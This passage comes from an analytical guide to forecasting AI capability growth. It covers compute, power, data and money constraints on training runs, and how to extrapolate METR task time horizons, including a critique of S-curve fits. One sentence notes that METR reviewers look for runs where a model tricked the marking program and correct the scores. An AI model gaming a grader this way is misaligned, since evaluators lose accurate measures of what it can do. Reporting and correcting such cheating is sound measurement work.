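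Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of efficiency gains requires labour to speed up by roughly the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to around 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. This calculation multiplies uncertain numbers, and self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024 and inferred only that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some colleagues disagree even with that.

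Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much efficiency each extra unit of research yields. Economists of AI measure this with a number, $r$, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Automated research can keep speeding itself up if $r$ is above 1, but the acceleration fades if $r$ is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Cotra argues that simple extrapolation of a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. Epoch AI's essay tentatively argues against a runaway process, because gains that depend on scale would still need larger training runs, but its author gives about a 15% chance of efficiency rising by a factor of 100,000 in a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

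A planner can run the forecast at several speeds without settling this. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress at twice the usual speed would take two years instead of four to match the 33,000-fold increase. At 1.4 times the usual speed it would take 2.9 years, and across METR's range 1.3 to 3.1 years. Google's finding supports leaving the industry's average at four years. But the date when someone first has a dangerous ability depends on the fastest laboratory, so a planner forecasting that date should give Anthropic's pace more weight than the average.

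## How to test a projection against chips, power and money

A projection of effective compute depends on someone making the chips, supplying the electricity and paying for both. To check it, a forecaster can ask how much of each input the projected training run needs, how much could be available by the date of the run, and what developers would do if they got less.

### Epoch AI's study of 2030

The best-known check of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024. The largest training runs then used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and were growing fourfold a year, a pace that would reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ in 2030. The researchers estimated the total supply of power and chips in 2030 from suppliers' expansion plans and industry forecasts. They assumed one developer could put 10% to 40% of that supply into a single run lasting two to nine months.

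Their estimate of the power needed shows the method. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be 5,000 times larger. But by 2030 the researchers expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, less precise arithmetic to double that again, and training runs to last three times as long:

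$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

On the supply side, they expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, with uses other than AI taking 60. That left 30 for AI, of which the best-supplied developer might use 26%, or 8 gigawatts, for one run. The run was therefore feasible, but with little power to spare.

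| Input | Largest training run it would allow by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across several sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays in passing results between chips | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Combining all the limits gave a ceiling of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, with power likely to be the first limit reached and chips the second. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

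The unconstrained projection, in which compute grows 4.5-fold a year, exceeds this ceiling. Starting from Grok 4, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in July 2025, the projection passes $2 \times 10^{29}$ in mid-2029 and reaches about $1.7 \times 10^{30}$ by the end of 2030, more than eight times the ceiling. That is still within the ranges for chips and for power across several sites, so it isn't impossible. But a forecaster who wants to keep the projection has to show that supply is growing faster than Epoch AI expected.

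### Chips, packaging and memory

So far, the supply of chips has grown about as fast as Epoch AI thought possible. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses a step called CoWoS packaging to join processors to stacks of fast memory. In 2024, this step and the memory limited production. TSMC was then expected to package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the figure for the end of 2026 at 130,000. That is growth of about 95% a year, near the top of the 30% to 100% range in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

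Demand grew even faster. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports the July assessment by TSMC's chief executive. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, the company has considered charging 20% more for packaging. Memory is also in short supply. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the three remaining global suppliers had unprecedented power over prices.

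According to the 2024 study, wafer supply itself was unlikely to be the main limit. But by September 2026, TSMC was also short of capacity on its two most advanced manufacturing processes (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). This shortage could last longer than the one in packaging, because packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), while a new chip factory takes years to build.

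TSMC's plans imply slower growth from here. AsiaAI.FYI reports a target of 260,000 packaged wafers a month by 2028. If TSMC gets there at the end of that year, packaging will have grown 41% a year. The 2024 study assumed that each year's chips would be 44% faster, so the computing power of new chips would grow each year by a factor of

$$1.41 \times 1.44 \approx 2.0$$

This figure is rough, because newer chips are often larger and use more of each wafer, and other companies are adding packaging capacity. But the same calculation for the past two years gives 2.8, fairly close to the actual growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

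New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump, as it did when Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The world's supply of AI compute is therefore growing more slowly than the largest training runs have. Developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in less than two and a half years. Developers could also devote more of their own chips to one run, or train for longer, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely.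 For training runs to keep growing 4.5-fold a year until late 2030, chip production would almost certainly have to speed up. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

### Electricity

Developers can afford the electricity but may not get it in time. The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it ran. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but delivering the power can take much longer. American projects waited five years on average for a grid connection, new transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two.

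The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of 108 gigawatts, up from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The agency warned that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Epoch AI has since estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A 16-gigawatt run would draw about 15% as much power as the agency expects all the world's data centres to use on average that year.

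So far, developers have found ways to get power without relying on the grid. xAI, for example, ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, but plans that Epoch AI compiled in June 2026 show a pause. xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and no known site would beat it until October 2027. The record would reach 3.7 million by January 2028, doubling about every ten months. Some companies may be building sites that nobody has spotted. Even at the slower pace, one site would reach 20 million H100 equivalents by early 2030, the number needed for a run of $2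 \times 10^{29}$ operations.

Estimates of construction time can also be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger data centres take longer to build, which will slow the growth of compute. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion site, then expected in late 2029 or 2030. In the June 2026 plans, Hyperion takes the record in January 2028, so the earlier estimate now looks about two years too late. The general argument may still be right.

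If no single site can get enough power, developers can split a training run across several. The 2024 study calculated that even data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could exchange updates quickly enough. Developers can also build abroad. An OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates was due to reach 2 million H100 equivalents by 2028. A power shortage in the United States could therefore change which governments have leverage over AI without slowing its development much.

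### Training data

Data has the widest range of any input in the 2024 study. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the web had roughly 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Developers get the best results when they increase model size and data together, so 30 times the data would support about 900 times the compute, or $8 \times 10^{28}$ operations. If the trend at the time continued, developers would use up the text in about five years. Images and video could plausibly triple the supply of data.

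*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around the same time that compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029. It also suggests that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. If so, developers couldn't rely on reasoning training to replace the missing text.

They could also have models write new training data. The 2024 study estimated that writing good enough data might take as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total for a run. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it doubles in less than six months. Quality is the larger problem, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid but can't easily check whether a political judgement is sound. Hacking is mostly checkable, since an exploit either works or doesn't, so a shortage of text should slow AI hackers less than AI analysts.

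### Money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The 6-gigawatt run in the 2024 study would therefore need one or more sites costing up to $300 billion in total. When the study came out, the largest cloud companies together spent less than that in a year.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth up to 2030. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, so those forecasts imply that compute purchases will grow 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. The 2027 figure is close to the one from TSMC's packaging plans.

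The flat line after 2027 is less reliable because analysts have been underestimating this spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

Together, the cloud companies can no longer pay for this growth from the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from operations was growing only 23%. On those trends, spending overtook operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026, though the result is sensitive to the starting date and the season. Oracle has already passed that point and Microsoft is not due to reach it until 2028, but all five companies are still profitable.

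The large cloud companies are borrowing to make up the difference. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that these companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put their combined debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments at just over $4 trillion, which is the most they could owe, not an expected loss.

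Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). The company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter as revenue growth slowed to about 47% over the previous quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year if that rate lasted, which it probably won't.

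These sums are far larger than those spent in the AI boom of the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme together cost about $1.4 billion, or perhaps $4 billion in 2026 prices. The large cloud companies now spend that much in two days, though not all of it on AI. The larger sums don't make success more likely. Most of the money now comes from companies and lenders, who can lose confidence much faster than a ministry ends a ten-year programme.

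### Conviction or bubble

The spending can be read as well-informed people betting their own money on AI, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as real evidence. Customers want more than the companies can supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers who faced usage limits and outages because the company lacked servers. Investors have also lent to Anthropic in expectation of future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

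The same loans also support the other reading, that this is a bubble. Of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for Anthropic's chips, $30 billion has a guarantee from Broadcom, which profits from selling those chips. Google similarly backs the rent on data centres that will house them. If Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers would lose a customer and have to cover its debts in the same month. Investors did commit the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. (Some of that difference exists because the unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment.)

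The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud providers. This seems to contradict Epoch AI, but smaller providers probably find it harder to borrow than a leading laboratory backed by Google and Broadcom.

Both readings could be right. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow. Traffic did grow, but many of the companies still went bankrupt and much of the cable lay unused for years. A similar crash in AI would mainly delay the next generation of data centres. Existing chips would keep running, perhaps at lower prices that more attackers could afford. A security planner should therefore treat a crash as a risk to the growth rate after about 2027, not as a reason to expect existing capabilities to disappear.

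### What slower growth does to a forecast

The unconstrained projection reaches a 33,000-fold gain in effective compute in four years. If compute growth drops from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, roughly what the packaging plans imply, and efficiency still triples, the same gain takes

$$\frac{\ln 33{,}000}{\ln(2 \times 3)} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

The forecast moves from late 2030 to autumn 2032. A bottleneck of this kind delays a forecast without refuting it.

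But efficiency might not keep tripling. Researchers find better methods by training many trial models, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments use about a third of AI's power, with the rest split between training and serving customers. If chips are scarce, experiments have to compete with paying customers for them. Epoch AI finds that demand for model output is already growing much faster than supply, although better software and hardware also let companies serve more output from the same compute.

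Economists don't know how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI laboratories. In one version of their model, researchers could largely make up for missing compute with more labour. In another, which allowed for the increasing compute needed for experiments on the largest models, they could hardly do so.

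If compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, it falls from 2.17 doublings a year to one, or 46% of the earlier rate. If all efficiency gains depend on experiments getting larger, they slow by the same proportion, from threefold to 1.66-fold a year. If half of them do, efficiency grows about 2.2-fold a year.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to a 33,000-fold gain |
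|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 3× | 4.0 |
| 2× | 3× | 5.8 |
| 2× | 2.2× | 7.0 |
| 2× | 1.66× | 8.7 |
| 2× | 9× | 3.6 |
| None | 3× | 9.5 |

The ninefold row shows what happens if AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains, a smaller speedup than Cotra estimates AI has already produced at Anthropic. The faster gains would more than make up for the slower growth in compute, but it would be optimistic to assume they would continue at that pace throughout a shortage of chips for experiments.

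Only a very severe limit would push the forecast beyond most planning horizons. If compute stopped growing and efficiency gains fell to half their usual pace, the same increase would take 19 years. *Slowdown After 2028* uses a different method and gives a similar estimate. It finds that after growth in compute slows, the progress of about six years of scaling could take 20 to 25 years.

### Limits that gave way and limits that held

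People have predicted the end of Moore's law for most of its history. In the late 1970s many engineers thought that chipmakers could not use light to print features much smaller than one micrometre. Thirty years later chipmakers were using light to print features under 50 nanometres. The economist Rebecca Henderson showed in 1995 that experts had repeatedly expected this method to reach its limit sooner than it did, because they underestimated how much lenses and other components would improve. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel wrote in *Science* that several obstacles to smaller transistors had no known solution. Chipmakers later overcame them with new materials.

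Some of the limits were real, though. In 1975 Gordon Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time from one year to two, and Intel said in 2015 that its pace was closer to two and a half. Clock speeds stopped climbing rapidly in about 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Intel had predicted 10 gigahertz by 2011, and desktop processors still haven't reached it. Chipmakers responded by putting more processors on each chip, which later suited AI very well. Extrapolating the total calculations per chip therefore worked much better than extrapolating clock speed, which gave badly wrong forecasts.

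Forecasters of supersonic passenger flight ignored an economic limit. Airliners went from about 200 miles an hour in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 in the late 1950s. At that growth rate they would have reached about 1,700 by 1980, and Boeing was designing one to fly slightly faster. American officials expected airlines to have about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990. But Congress stopped funding Boeing's aircraft in 1971, only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and airliners in 2026 fly at about the same speed as those in 1958. Concorde worked technically, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and few people would pay the fare.

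These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest looking at costs as well as physics. The cost of a transistor kept falling as engineers worked around each obstacle, whereas flying faster made each aircraft seat more expensive. AI looks more like the transistor in that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. But the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to build, as seats did with Concorde, so developers could stop making much larger models while existing abilities went on getting cheaper. Such a limit might delay the first appearance of a new ability by several years, but it would do little to prevent widespread misuse of existing ones.

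### Signs that a limit has begun to bind

High prices and sold-out factories show that demand exceeds supply, but supply can still be doubling every nine months. A forecaster should look for a change in the growth rate, or for one input going unused because another is missing.

| Input | Strong sign of a binding limit | Weaker sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The computing power of chips sold grows less than twofold a year for four quarters in a row | TSMC raises packaging prices |
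| Power | Chips sit in storage because their data centre has no electricity, or nobody beats Colossus 2 by early 2028 | Long queues for grid connections, which include many speculative projects |
| Data | Much larger training runs improve only skills that a computer can check | One disappointing model |
| Money | Cloud companies cut spending plans although chips and sites are available, or investors won't lend even with a supplier's guarantee | AI share prices fall |

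The strong signs would appear at different times. A fall in lending would affect sites that open a year or two later, and a slowdown in chip sales would affect models released several months to a year after that. Training compute gives the least warning, because outsiders need time to estimate it. An analyst who follows quarterly chip sales and spending plans could lower the forecast growth rate for 2028 during 2027, but waiting for growth in training compute to slow will make the revision late.

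## How to extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete

A projection of effective compute doesn't show what a model will be able to do, so many trend forecasters extrapolate ability directly, usually with METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. Unlike an ordinary test score, a horizon has no maximum, so it can keep growing after models have solved all the easy tasks. It is also easier for people outside the field to understand, because they know roughly what a programmer can do in a day.

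### From stopwatch to trend line

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that marks the answer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, and an attempt fails if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

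*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task, but that 29% of the tasks had no usable human completion times, so METR had to use an expert's estimate for those.

Next, METR gives the tasks to a model, with software tools and six separate runs at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program, and change the scores where necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success, $p$, to the human task length, $t$:

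$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon at 50% success and, for illustration, $\beta$ is 0.6. It then succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, but reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Quoting a horizon without its success rate can therefore mislead readers by a factor of five.

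The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were among the best when they came out, and fit a straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

If $d$ is in months, the horizon doubles every $1/b$ months. The first and last models in METR's original study provide a rough check. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings in 72 months, so the horizon doubled every 6.8 months on average. METR's fit gave about seven months.

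Models usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for that long. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

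### Three doubling times

METR has published three headline rates, each from a different set of tasks.

| Published | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer | about 7 months, for models since 2019 | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer | 4.3 months, for models since 2023 | 6.9× |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks added, and more open-ended ones | 3.6 months | 10× |

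Much of the first drop in doubling time comes from the choice of starting year, so this table doesn't by itself show steady acceleration. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was already 165 days, or 5.4 months. Leaving out the years before 2023 therefore accounts for about 1.6 months of the drop, and the new tasks account for the other 1.1. Since 2019, the doubling time has been the same on the old and new tasks, at 196 days.

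In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or scored incorrectly. Although the models hadn't changed, the new set lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it didn't choose them by a strict rule.

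*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the November rate, a doubling every 3.6 months. This is faster than the January rate for models since 2023, but slower than the January rate for models since 2024, which was a doubling every 89 days, or 2.9 months. A forecaster could use the first comparison to say that progress sped up during 2026 or the second to say that it slowed down, but the tasks changed too much for either conclusion to be safe.

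*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had recently been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a low base, and couldn't keep doing so for much longer. The November rate was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by then.

### When will the horizon reach a working month?

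An analyst might want to know when a model will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

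Multiplying the number of doublings by each doubling time gives the waiting time in months. The table also includes waiting times for tasks that take a working week and a working year, calculated in the same way.

| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | February 2027 | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Month (167 hours) | April 2028 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
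| Year (2,000 hours) | May 2030 | September 2028 | April 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of tasks Opus 4.6 can complete, and warns against taking the central figure literally. If that length doubles every 4.3 months, AI would reach tasks that take a working month in November 2027 starting from the bottom of the interval, or in the summer of 2026 starting from the top. The uncertainty in this one measurement shifts the date by more than a year, about as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest doubling times.

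The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. According to the same post, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

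By 20 November 2026, when METR published its new results, the three trend lines had reached about 31, 55 and 75 hours. The old tasks were too short to distinguish between these values. The new set includes much longer tasks, and the faster rate METR found with this set favours the two dates in 2027 over spring 2028.

Scores on other tests point the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon, and gets 26.7 hours on 1 September, at 80% success. The 50% horizon would be longer still, but the slowest line had reached only about 24 hours by that date. (Naam made the conversion in order to attack it, for reasons that concern real work and not the test.)

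METR's November results cover public models. Companies also have unreleased models, so the first system with a month-long horizon will probably exist before METR can publish a measurement of it. An analyst worried about a single early user should make the forecast date earlier by that delay.

*The Customer Is the Builder* puts a range around such dates by fitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the models and reporting the 5th to 95th percentiles of the crossing dates. According to the paper, this range reflects only which models are in the sample, not which tasks METR chose. After the changes of January 2026, the choice of tasks looks at least as important. Resampling both models and tasks would represent the uncertainty better, but would still leave out the possibility that the curve bends.

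### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that it was already bending. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

$$h = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(d-d_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $d_0$ is the turning point, after which the curve rises more and more slowly. Their fit put the turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

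They also proposed a more detailed model, in which ability is the product of the basic language model and step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview. Each follows its own S-curve, and reasoning raises the level that the basic model reaches. In this model, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

In this model, as in Ray Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, growth can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version for a fixed number of technologies that pass their turning points one after another. Total growth is exponential until the first turning point, slows at each one, and stops after the last.

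In that simplified version, the doubling time can only get longer. METR's doubling times got shorter, so keeping the theory requires adding new technologies along the way, as Ge and colleagues do with reasoning. But if new technologies have kept arriving, the theory gives no particular reason to expect them to stop in 2026.

The researchers compared the curves by how far each one missed METR's horizons. The last column below shows the square root of the average squared miss, in minutes.

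| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve looks like a clear winner in a comparison that favours it. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise exactly the error shown in the table, which is measured in minutes. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves aren't directly comparable for this reason, and that their curve has more parameters.

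The choice between measuring errors in minutes and in logarithms matters a great deal. A curve that is 18 minutes too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR measured at 173 minutes, is off by 10%, which is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that is 18 minutes too high for GPT-2 predicts a horizon of 18 minutes for a model that managed two seconds, an error of more than 500-fold. The two errors count equally in minutes, but in squared logarithms the second counts about 4,000 times as heavily as the first.

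A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly uses the first five years of data. Over a few months, many curves look roughly straight and so resemble the middle of an S-curve. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon seems better, because measurement errors are proportional to the horizon. METR's intervals typically run from about half the estimate to about double it, whether the estimate is four minutes or four hours.

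### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Some algebra shows why. While the horizon is far below $K$, the S-curve is almost exactly

$$h \approx K e^{-r d_0} \times e^{r d}$$

The data determine $r$ and the product $K e^{-r d_0}$, but not the ceiling $K$ and the date of the turning point $d_0$ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged. An S-curve that levels off at 100 hours and one that levels off at 10,000 hours would look the same today.

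An S-curve looks much like an exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. The percentage by which it falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% lower at 10% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. With measurements that can be wrong by a factor of two, nobody could reliably see the bend before about the halfway point. So METR's data can't rule out a levelling-off at some longer horizon, just as they couldn't establish one at a few hours.

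Later measurements are evidence against the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which their fit places in June 2025. The best measured horizons were then about 100 minutes on the old tasks, so the ceiling was somewhere near 200 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the interval was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6, released days before the paper, had a measured horizon of about 720 minutes, and even the bottom of its interval, 318 minutes, is well above the ceiling.

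The model with two S-curves is harder to dismiss, since it allows reasoning to keep improving quickly until mid-2026. But a component at its turning point can double only once more. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would use up most of the remaining growth by about the end of September 2026. If horizons are still doubling at that rate in early 2027, this model will have failed too.

Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They made the more modest claim that the curve alone can't show when growth will stop, and that claim still holds. METR also tested a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a fixed date) on the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That is good evidence about growth in those years, but it doesn't show which curve growth will follow over the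 next three.

A forecaster has to estimate the chance of a slowdown from other evidence, such as the supply of chips, power and money. Those limits look most likely to slow growth after about 2027. The two dates for a month-long horizon that are best supported by the November results fall before then, while every date for a year-long horizon falls after. The year-long projection should therefore have a much wider range, with most of the extra width on the late side.

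### What a doubling is worth

Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two jumps look the same on a logarithmic chart. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, whereas the reanalysis estimated the shape of that relationship from the data.

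Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do a typical 4-minute task could nearly do a typical 15-minute one. The new curves predicted held-out task results better than METR's method did on all 12 measures the researchers tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the new curves have little effect on estimates for the latest models. The researchers don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

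Their warning about longer tasks matters more for a forecast. The 228 tasks cover only up to roughly 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond that. A month of work may be mostly a week of work repeated, in which case a model that can do the week will soon manage the month, and the horizon would jump from 40 hours to 167. Or long projects may require some skill that shorter ones don't, in which case the horizon would stall. Either could happen with the same rate of improvement in the model's underlying ability.

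Forecasters can avoid this problem by plotting the ability score itself instead of converting it to hours. When Nguyen and Fithian did this, the scores nearly matched METR's published line after suitable rescaling. So METR's chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also uses a scale other than hours. It uses the same statistics, so an easy benchmark that every model passes and a hard one that few pass can both contribute. The index covers far more kinds of work than METR's tasks and doesn't require timing people. But a planner can't tell from an index score of 166 what the model can do. To estimate a horizon, forecasters fit the relationship between index scores and horizons on models that have both, then apply it to newer models that have only an index score. For the newest models, this extends the relationship beyond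 16 hours, where METR's older measurements are least reliable.

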